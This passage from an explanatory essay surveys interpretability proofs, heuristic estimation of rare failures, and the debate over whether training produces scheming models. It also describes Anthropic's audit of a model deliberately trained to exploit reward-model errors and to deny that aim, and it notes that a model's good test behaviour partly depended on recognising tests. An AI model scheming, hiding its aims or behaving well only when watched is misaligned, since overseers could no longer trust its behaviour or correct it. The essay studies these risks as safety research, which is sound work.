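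Modular addition provided a harder test because the network has a layer of neurons. Zhong and colleagues had shown that the neurons in a pizza network turn the average of two points on a circle into the right answer, but only by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons do it. They studied addition modulo 59 in a network with 512 neurons, each of which has an angle φ. For one frequency, the neurons' combined contribution to the score of answer c approximates

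∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c)

where the integral runs over the full circle. The right-hand side is the wave that peaks at the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in the schoolbook method of estimating an area. The approximation works because the neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

The curve is never steeper than 2, so the widths and positions of the rectangles limit how far their total area can be from the true area. That limit holds for every pair of numbers, and computing it doesn't require running the network on any of them. Yip and colleagues proved that the error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the real error was 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% still gives some information, so the explanation passed the test, but the bound was at least ten times too high. Errors in neighbouring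 rectangles partly cancel, and the researchers found no computationally efficient way to prove by how much.

The attempt also led the researchers to correct their account of what these networks do. The clock formula fitted this pizza network's scores better than the pizza formula did, accounting for 98% of the variation against 86%. The researchers traced this to a smaller wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds to the right answer's score for numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle, where the pizza method is weakest. A computer could have checked every pair of numbers, so the proof was valuable mainly for what it revealed about the explanation.

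People wrote these proofs by hand for particular tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one list of features. The proof follows the reconstruction error through the network:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

K is the most that a layer can amplify a difference in its input. If K were 3 in every layer, the bound would have to allow for an error growing 59,049-fold over ten layers, even if the real network never amplified errors that much. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bounds were informative within a single layer of neurons but not for the model as a whole.

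Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron, so the researchers penalised such overlaps while training the crosscoder. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without it. Reducing the overlaps should make proofs easier, but heavier penalties made the reconstruction worse.

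### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (June 2024) argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts of a network, including accidental ones, and it is very hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it.

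The Alignment Research Center proposes heuristic explanations instead. These give a best estimate by assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. The center's *Research update* uses the example of adding up the 101st through 120th digits of a square root. With no further information, each of the 20 digits counts as 4.5, so the estimate is 90. When someone works out a digit, its value replaces the 4.5, and the estimate is exact once all 20 are known.

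Interpretability researchers already reason this way. If a circuit diagram shows one curve detector activating another, they assume that no unseen neuron cancels the effect, while a proof would have to show that none does. The center's researchers produced a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, because it approximated the small errors instead of assuming their worst-case values.

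An estimate can be wrong if someone has overlooked some structure in the network, such as the hidden trigger of a backdoor. The center proposes searching for explanations while the model trains, so that they can account for whatever training builds in, including a backdoor, but nobody has done this for a large model.

### How to tell when an explanation is complete

To measure how much an explanation leaves out, the center uses what it calls surprise accounting. It counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss:

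total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once those facts are known.

The center's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin toss coming up heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. But the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations. Taking this into account reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The table adds further observations one at a time.

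| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation shows that the two halves always give opposite answers, so one of them is always TRUE. The circuit's designer chose one half at random and made the other its negation, so there should be no better explanation.

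The center considers an explanation of a trained network complete when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. Like the compression bound on generalisation, this standard favours short descriptions. Under it, a lookup table counts as a full explanation of memorised facts if nothing shorter exists.

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks for testing this standard. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The center's researchers explained three of them to different degrees.

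| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

The 10-parameter network divides all pairs of inputs into six regions. In each, its choice depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers. In four regions, we only need to know which of the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ is larger. In the other two, the coefficients need to be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. This mismatch implies one error in roughly 13,000 pairs, close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits, which the researchers think is plausibly as much optimisation as training needed.

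Checking every region stops working in larger networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the 432-parameter network, the researchers identified what 5 of the 16 neurons compute. One tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and others do similar calculations with one number left out. The researchers used this idea to design a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, and the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate that network's accuracy well.

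The standard is demanding. Identifying what five neurons do would count as good progress in most interpretability research, but here the explanation must account for the network's mistakes as well as its successes. Modular addition was easier in this respect because the network was always right. Still, language models can easily perform tasks like these, so a field that can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters is far from fully explaining a language model.

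### Estimating rare failures

Since 2025, the center has concentrated on outperforming random sampling at predicting what a network will output. *ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025) says that this goal is more concrete and more directly useful than the earlier ones. The center conjectures that, for any trained network, some method can use the weights and suitable hints about the network's structure to estimate its output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

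Such a method would be most valuable for failures too rare to sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared several approaches on small language models. Importance sampling makes the dangerous inputs more common, then corrects the estimate for the change. If a harmful output follows a word that appears in one input per million, a tester can make the word appear in one input out of ten and divide the count by 100,000. Extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs and uses it to calculate how often activations would reach the region that produces the rare output.

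On one of the models, two versions of importance sampling had average error scores of 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 and 5.8 for two versions of extrapolation and 6.5 for guessing the same probability every time. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that look inside the network still beat simple sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports problems with both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers them, so its estimate is zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate, because extreme activations are more common in language models than the fitted distribution implies. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If a tenth of the inputs at each step reach the next, an event nine steps away has a probability of one in a billion. The method requires a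 score that rises as an input gets closer to causing the event, and a trigger that works like a password might not provide one.

The Alignment Research Center obtained stronger results by starting with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running it. In the simplest case, a single neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron sets negative totals to zero. A formula then gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, the method passes a description of the full distribution from layer to layer, including how it departs from a bell curve.

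The Alignment Research Center proved that the method beats sampling for wide enough networks of a fixed depth. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations, although it often took longer to run because the researchers hadn't optimised the code. It sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as many operations as N samples would take. N samples are almost useless for estimating probabilities that small. The center has since launched a contest for better methods, with at least $100,000 in total prizes, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

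None of this yet works for trained networks. Training creates particular departures from a bell curve that can matter a great deal, and a method would need hints about which ones to follow. The researchers compare their result to the base case of a proof by induction. They would next have to update the hints after each training step, which they expect to be much harder. If they succeed, developers could train directly on estimates that include rare disasters, even ones that never occur in the training examples.

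Suitable hints also may not always exist. The center's computational no-coincidence conjecture is, roughly, that when a network has a property far too unlikely to arise by chance, there is some explanation that an efficient program can check. To test this, researchers need to know how networks would behave by chance. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes using certain wide random networks as the baseline, because their outputs for different inputs are nearly independent.

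### Proofs need a specification

A common objection to formal guarantees is that nobody can write down what they should guarantee. The theorem of Gross and colleagues needs a rule for scoring each answer and a probability for each input. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, the rule takes one line and every list is equally likely. No comparable rule exists for judging whether an answer deceives its reader. Whether a piece of code does harm also depends on who runs it and on which computers, so a theorem about harm would need a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. If that model were wrong, the system could be dangerous even though the proof was valid.

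Heuristic estimates face the same objection. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, one has to specify which inputs the system will receive and define catastrophe precisely enough for a computer to recognise it. A second network could detect catastrophes, but the estimate would then be the probability that this network reports one, and its reports might be wrong.

Defenders can reply that narrower guarantees would still help. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) explicitly focuses on verifying circuits rather than whole language models. It asks whether a circuit always makes the same decision as a short reference program over a stated set of inputs, or whether irrelevant changes to the input ever affect its decision. A solver, a program that searches for proofs, either confirms the claim or finds a counterexample. Neither question requires a theory of human values. The answers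 could show that an explanation holds beyond the examples researchers tested it on, though they wouldn't establish that a model is safe.

Explanations of language models often need such a check, because researchers derive them from a sparse autoencoder or transcoder that stands in for part of the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these explanations are. When they replaced one word with a synonym, only about 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest autoencoder features in GPT-2 remained in the worst layer. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, about 2 remained. The other open models they tested usually kept more features but still lost many.

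Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym replacements. To separate the model's instability from the autoencoder's, Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the autoencoder can deviate from the model. They constructed a region containing the activations for many paraphrases of a sentence, then used a verification program to bound the largest difference anywhere in that region. The bound was fairly small in early layers and much larger in later ones. The actual differences also grew, so the increase wasn't due only to a cautious proof method.

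They retrained the autoencoder for one layer with this bound in mind, and the bound fell by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature survives every paraphrase in the region.

### The largest models so far

The strongest claims cover the smallest models.

| Work | Model | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 8,320 weights | Accuracy over all inputs |
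| Yip and colleagues | About 200,000 weights | Error in the explanation of one layer, over all inputs |
| *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* | 33 million parameters | Error within one layer of neurons |
| Ladner and Althoff | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and other open models | Match between a layer and its stand-in, near chosen sentences |

The GPT-2 result treats each layer separately. Ladner and Althoff built the region for each layer from activations they recorded there, because existing verification programs can't follow every paraphrase through the whole model. *BlockCert* (2025) also certifies blocks of a transformer separately, with the aim of eventually combining the certificates into a statement about the entire model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) carried guarantees about attention through up to four layers, but in an artificial transformer.

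*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) describes proofs of a model's accuracy and provable guarantees for its circuits as still limited to small models, because both are hard to scale to modern transformers. Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether their approach can scale. They think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability researchers can find sufficiently faithful explanations of large models.

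## Checking a model for hidden aims

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave well, so developers judge these models mainly by testing them. Some safety researchers argue that tests can't show what a model is aiming at, meaning the outcome that its actions tend to bring about across many situations. The argument runs as follows:

1. Tests cover only some of the inputs a model will meet.
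2. Models with different aims can behave identically on the tested inputs.
3. Inductive bias determines which of these models training produces.
4. No theory predicts that bias for large models.
5. Good behaviour in tests therefore doesn't settle what a model's aim is.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because random testing can easily miss a rare failure, and a capable model may also be able to tell a test from ordinary use. More tests don't help with the second problem if the model recognises those too.

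A video game agent is a simple example of the second premise. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand edge. It scored well, but it had learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) points out that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. More varied inputs can therefore distinguish some aims that looked the same before.

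They may not separate all of them. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes four kinds of model that could do well in training.

| Kind of model | Why it scores well in training |
|---|---|
| Training saint | It pursues the goal that training rewards |
| Reward seeker | It pursues the reward itself |
| Misgeneralised model | It pursues another goal that leads to well-rewarded actions |
| Schemer | It has a longer-term goal and behaves well to gain power later |

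Moving the coin exposes a misgeneralised model but would not expose a schemer, which would collect the coin wherever it lay for as long as it expected good behaviour to serve its goal. Carlsmith lists three requirements for scheming. The model has to understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It has to care about what happens after the episode, his term for the period over which training rewards its actions. And it has to expect that scoring well now will give it, or other AIs, more power to achieve its goal later.

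The third premise is close to true by definition, since inductive bias means whatever favours one solution over others that fit the data. The fourth is slightly too strong. Li and colleagues, for example, predicted which prompts would make a fine-tuned model give harmful answers, but they already knew about emergent misalignment, which no theory had predicted.

The conclusion is modest. It doesn't imply that a well-behaved model has a bad aim, or that tests are worthless. How much a test shows depends on how often a schemer would pass it. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed models trained with roughly the methods of 2023, and says that he is pulling the number from his gut. Suppose that figure is right for some model, that a model without a hidden aim always passes, and that a schemer passes with probability m. The probability that a model that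 has passed is a schemer is then

0.25m / (0.25m + 0.75)

If the tests catch half of all schemers, passing them lowers the probability that a model is scheming from 25% to about 14%. If they catch only one schemer in a hundred, the probability falls to 24.8%. With tests that weak, the result matters far less than the starting probability, which depends on what training tends to produce.

### Counting schemers

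Evan Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that training will produce schemers by default. He gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and then has to classify the same shapes with the colours swapped. Classifying by colour and classifying by shape both fit the training data perfectly, but networks consistently go by colour. Similarly, he argues, a schemer and a model with the intended aim would behave identically in training, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias.

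Hubinger says that researchers don't understand these biases well, so he considers two possibilities. In one, training favours simple solutions and ends at much the same solution whatever path it takes. In the other, the solution depends on the path.

For the first possibility, he imagines a model made of knowledge of the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. Any capable model needs the first two, so a schemer and a model with the intended aim differ in their goals. The model with the intended aim has to contain a description of that aim, or at least something that reliably points to it. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins or stamps, because each gives it the same reason to behave well in training. Many more schemers are therefore possible, and the simplest of them has a very simple goal.

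Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 problems right has about 430 million digits. A typical one of these functions gets about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. If training picked one of them at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but it generalised.

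Neural networks can also represent functions that don't generalise. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on a test, while an ordinary network scored 98.5%. The bad solutions were often close to the good one in weight space, but ordinary training did not lead to them.

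The comparison refutes any argument that treats all functions as equally likely. But Hubinger and others replied in the comments that one should count the ways of implementing a function, not the functions themselves. Suppose training picks a 100-bit computer file at random from those that fit the data. The rule for addition takes up 30 bits and the other 70 can be anything, so 2⁷⁰ files contain the rule. A lookup table of the training problems takes up 60 bits and the other 40 determine the answers to new problems, so 2⁴⁰ files contain the table. Those 2⁴⁰ files could compute about a trillion different functions, while the rule is a single function. But 2³⁰ times as many files contain the rule, so training is about a billion times more likely to pick the rule than a lookup table.

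The corrected count therefore predicts generalisation, and it can be applied to aims as well. Suppose the intended aim takes G bits to specify. A schemer's goal bits can be almost anything, but it needs S extra bits for whatever makes it pursue a long-term goal by behaving well now. The ratio of files is then

schemers : models with the intended aim = 2^(G − S) : 1

If G is 50 and S is 40, schemers are 1,024 times as common, and swapping the values makes them 1,024 times as rare. Counting alone doesn't show whether G or S is larger.

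Hubinger expects G to grow as developers train models for more complicated aims, while S stays roughly fixed. He thinks S is small because a capable model needs to plan anyway. Both assumptions are open to question. G could be small if the network already represents the intended aim and only has to point to it. If a model learns malicious characters in pretraining, it presumably learns helpful ones too. Hubinger thinks a pointer to the intended aim is hard to get exactly right, and compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother.

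He acknowledges that the size of the difference is unknown and matters a great deal. A modest change to training might overcome a 10-bit bias towards schemers, but if the bias is 10,000 bits, developers may have to rethink how they train models.

Scheming also takes extra computation, because the model has to work out each time that behaving well serves its goal. A bias towards fast solutions would therefore make scheming less likely. Hubinger doubts that this will help much, because developers who want good performance will avoid strong limits on computation. Experiments on double descent found that the smallest network that can fit its training data tends to generalise worst. That evidence is indirect, because a network with fewer weights also has less room to describe a solution, so the experiments don't separate the effects of speed and simplicity.

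### What a random model would be

Belrose and Pope's larger objection is to the principle of indifference, the rule that every outcome should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it assigns depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A falling die can rotate to any angle, but it practically never comes to rest on a corner, so treating all final orientations as equally likely gives the wrong prediction.

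*Counting arguments in AI safety* (May 2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. If an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the edge, what is the probability that a random straight line across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle?

| How the line is chosen | Probability |
|---|---|
| Pick its two ends at random on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle | 1/2 |
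| Pick its midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

All three methods look fair, so the question has no answer until someone says how the line is chosen. According to the essay, a random AI goal is just as poorly defined. The discussion below it adds a comparison with biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Evolution still produces legs repeatedly, because it doesn't pick sequences at random.

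The essay expresses scepticism about confident predictions in either direction. Its discussion says that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the more the counting differs from how developers train models. That seems right, except that networks offer a better starting point than lines in a circle.

Engineers set a network's initial weights by a known random procedure, so the share of possible initial settings that compute a given function is well defined. The volume hypothesis is about these shares, but researchers have measured them only in small networks, not in models capable of long-term aims.

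Belrose and Pope report that Carlsmith finds a looser version of the counting argument more convincing. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. Belrose and Pope answer that people could have said the same about overfitting. A defender of the argument can accept this, since it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously until experiments showed otherwise. Those experiments don't test for scheming, because the networks in them couldn't make plans about their own training.

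### Whether a model has a goal to count

The counting argument also assumes that a model stores its goal separately from its other abilities, so that one could replace the goal without changing them. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely, because it would be inefficient for a network to retain abilities that would serve any goal instead of specialising in the tasks it was given. They regard a goal as a summary of behaviour, and expect a network to learn many habits that depend on context.

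They add that even an explicit internal objective might not drive behaviour in the way people fear. For example, a hospital might use a language model to propose plans for an operation and a classifier to pick the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system compared an enormous number of plans, it might choose one in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. That plan would be bad, but it would exploit a flaw in the classifier and involve no plot to take over the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

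Carlsmith also thinks that goals in real models will probably be messy, but he assumes that models are goal-directed so that he can keep the two debates separate. The assumption is more plausible for systems trained to carry out long tasks, such as making money for a company over a year. He considers goals that extend beyond training more likely in such models.

Interpretability could make it clearer what the counting argument is about if researchers used it to show that a model represents a goal separately from the means of achieving it. The toxic persona feature doesn't show this, because a tendency to behave like a certain character is not the same as a goal that directs plans.

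### How training could reach a schemer

Counting finished models is the wrong method if the result depends on the path training takes. Hubinger cites experiments in which copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, performed equally well on examples similar to that data but generalised very differently. He therefore also considers which changes gradient descent would find first.

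Early in training, a model might pursue rough substitutes for the intended aim, such as collecting anything that looks like a gold coin. Later it learns a great deal about the world, including what its developers want. Gradient descent could then correct the substitutes one by one, but each correction brings a smaller improvement than the last. Hubinger thinks it would be quicker for the model to start caring about gold coins in the distant future. It would then have a reason to use everything it knows about its developers' wishes, because behaving well would keep it in use until it could collect the coins. Its performance would improve at once, and correcting its goal would bring no further improvement.

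Carlsmith points out that gradient descent changes the weights in tiny steps, so each step towards a long-term goal would have to improve the reward. He calls this a serious objection, but notes that people once found it equally hard to believe that eyes could evolve gradually. He also doubts that further training would leave a schemer's goal unchanged. If the goal is tangled up with the model's abilities, updates that improve the abilities may change the goal as well.

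Hubinger leans slightly towards thinking that the path training takes doesn't matter much, partly because networks that grok end up with an exact solution. Later work on modular addition weakens this evidence, because different networks reached the right answers by different algorithms. Those networks gave the same answers on every possible input, but the dispute about scheming concerns models that agree only on the training inputs.

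### The missing theorem

Both sides need a result about inductive bias that nobody has.

| Position | What theory would have to show |
|---|---|
| Hubinger, if the path doesn't matter | Weights that produce schemers are more probable than weights that produce the intended aim |
| Hubinger, if the path matters | Small steps that each improve the reward lead to a long-term goal before they lead to the intended aim |
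| Belrose and Pope | The bias that makes networks generalise also works against scheming |

Belrose and Pope offer some evidence that training tends not to produce schemers, models that hide their aims. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which might make long chains of reasoning hard to implement.

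Neither tendency seems strong enough to settle the matter. Work on conditional misalignment shows that training can produce sharp switches, even if the models weren't following a long-term plan. And a language model that writes out its reasoning can spread a long chain of steps over several passes through the network.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of simple counting is sound, but it only removes a reason to expect scheming. A probability that low requires good evidence that training works against scheming, and they cover that evidence only briefly. Hubinger's prediction is also weakly supported, since it relies on two biases, simplicity and speed, that he says are not the only factors.

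Existing theory predicts training in terms of losses, learning rates and patterns in the data, and nobody knows how to express an aim in comparable terms. Even if a theory could do this, someone would still have to examine a particular model to find out whether it is a schemer.

### A game with a known answer

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden aim by examining the model. Because a model can appear to behave well while having a hidden aim, *Auditing hidden objectives* proposes alignment audits, which are investigations that look for such aims. Testing whether an audit works requires a model whose hidden aim is already known, so the researchers built one.

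The aim was to exploit a weakness in a common training method. Developers often train a language model on scores from a second network, called a reward model, which imitates human ratings. A reward model makes mistakes, and a language model can get high scores by taking advantage of them. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, first taught a model about such mistakes and then trained it to exploit some of them. Published notes on the paper give the steps:

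1. Train the model on artificial documents that describe 52 mistakes that reward models make.
2. Fine-tune it on examples that exploit 47 of them.
3. Use reinforcement learning to reward it for exploiting those 47.
4. Penalise it for admitting its aim.

One of the mistakes the model learned was to depart from the usual naming convention in Python code. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Hubinger called the work a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project" that required new techniques.

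The researchers then had to check that the model had acquired a general aim and not just 47 separate habits. The model also exploited the five mistakes it had read about but never practised. When they described new mistakes in a prompt, the model followed them more than similar preferences that had nothing to do with reward models. A list of habits would not explain either result, but an aim to please reward models would. Behaviour on new inputs can therefore distinguish between two explanations, but the researchers could design the right inputs only because they knew what they were looking for.

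Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to reveal the aim, and examined the model's activations with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's features come with descriptions, which can give an auditor clues that the model's output doesn't. For example, a feature for reward models might become active while the model is writing ordinary code.

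The result shows that an audit can succeed, but not how reliable audits are. Even if the three successes were independent, they would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at which three teams would all succeed 5% of the time. The teams also examined the same model, so their results are weak evidence of how well audits would find other hidden aims. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so comparing them with the fourth team doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

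The training data may have made this aim unusually easy to find, because the researchers had taught the aim through documents that described it. A developer's ordinary training data wouldn't describe an aim that arose by accident. But the researchers had also trained this model to deny its aim, and a model with an accidental aim might not deny it. The model also wasn't trying to defeat the auditors' tools. A scheming model that understood how autoencoders work might be harder to audit.

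Giving some teams a model with no hidden aim would also help, because it would measure false alarms, which matter as much to a developer as missed problems. This control would be equivalent to testing an autoencoder on a network with random weights.

### Repeating the audit

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from Anthropic, describes two obstacles to using audits widely. Skilled people need a long time to audit each model, and the number of models keeps growing. It is also hard to know whether an audit has found everything. Games with human players provide little data on this because players differ in skill and can't replay a game without already knowing the answer.

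The proposed solution is to have AI agents do the audits. An agent can repeat the same auditing game many times without remembering the answer, so researchers can estimate how often it succeeds and compare tools by giving it one tool at a time. If an agent found a planted aim in 30 of 100 runs, researchers would know its success rate on that aim to within about nine percentage points, but they still wouldn't know its success rate on aims that nobody had planted. Using one model to audit another also raises the question of how to check that the auditing model can be trusted.

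Other researchers can now repeat the exercise on an open model with the same kind of hidden aim, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released as a test case for auditing techniques in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). This lets them check whether a tool worked because of something peculiar to Anthropic's original model.

Developers use interpretability to examine models before release, and report some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. This suggests that the model's good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising them. But suppressing a representation can have other effects, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how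 the model would behave in real use.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about how much such methods can achieve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* contrasts ambitious interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's mechanisms completely, with pragmatic interpretability, the attempt to get useful results on particular safety problems.

Amodei's hope for a reliable "MRI for AI" is closer to the ambitious view. With such a tool, developers could check each finished model without a theory of why training produced it. Cammarata's essay on neurons made this seem more achievable to some readers.

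Nanda argues that interpretability will not reliably find deception. Its tools make errors and leave part of the network unexplained, as the error nodes in Haiku's attribution graphs did, so when a search finds no deception, there may be none or the tools may have missed it. He also points out that the usual case for interpretability compares behavioural tests with an idealised version of it. Those tests are unreliable against a model that is trying to pass them, but that doesn't make interpretability reliable.

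His team at Google DeepMind has turned towards the pragmatic approach. Researchers start from a concrete problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try simple methods before complicated ones. If a plain classifier trained on a model's activations detects harmful requests better than an autoencoder, they use the classifier. This makes it harder for a field to spend years on explanations that look convincing but have no practical use.

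However, the approach depends on the choice of task. Finding a planted aim in an auditing game is a measurable stand-in for finding an unplanted one, but nobody knows how well success at the first predicts success at the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this kind of gap among the field's open problems and warns that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. Ambitious researchers can reasonably say that only a fuller account of the network would show how much a practical tool misses.

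### Layers of evidence and safety cases

A third view is that developers don't need a theory of deep learning or a complete account of a model, as long as they have enough kinds of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Developers could likewise combine tests of behaviour, audits, monitoring during use and limits on what a model can do. Belrose and Pope cite a finding by Miller and colleagues that lends this some support. Across many tasks and architectures, a model's measured performance predicted very well how it would perform on data that looked fairly different.

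Several imperfect checks can be much better than one. If three checks each independently miss 30% of models with hidden aims, together they miss only 2.7%. If they all miss the same models, the figure stays at 30%. The checks could easily fail together, for example if a model behaves well whenever it recognises that it is being examined. Checks that work in different ways are less likely to fail together, which is a good reason to include interpretability even if it is no more reliable than testing.

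Monitoring may also become less informative over time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that overseers could tell less about what its models were doing from what they could observe. It also called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft.

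A safety case shows which claims depend on the missing theory. A developer might argue that a model is too weak to cause a disaster, or that outside controls would stop it even if it tried. Neither claim requires knowing the model's aim, though both become harder to defend as models become more capable. If the developer argues instead that the model can be trusted, they have to explain why its good behaviour on tested inputs will continue on untested ones. At present that explanation has to rest on audits and past experience, because no theorem about training supports it.
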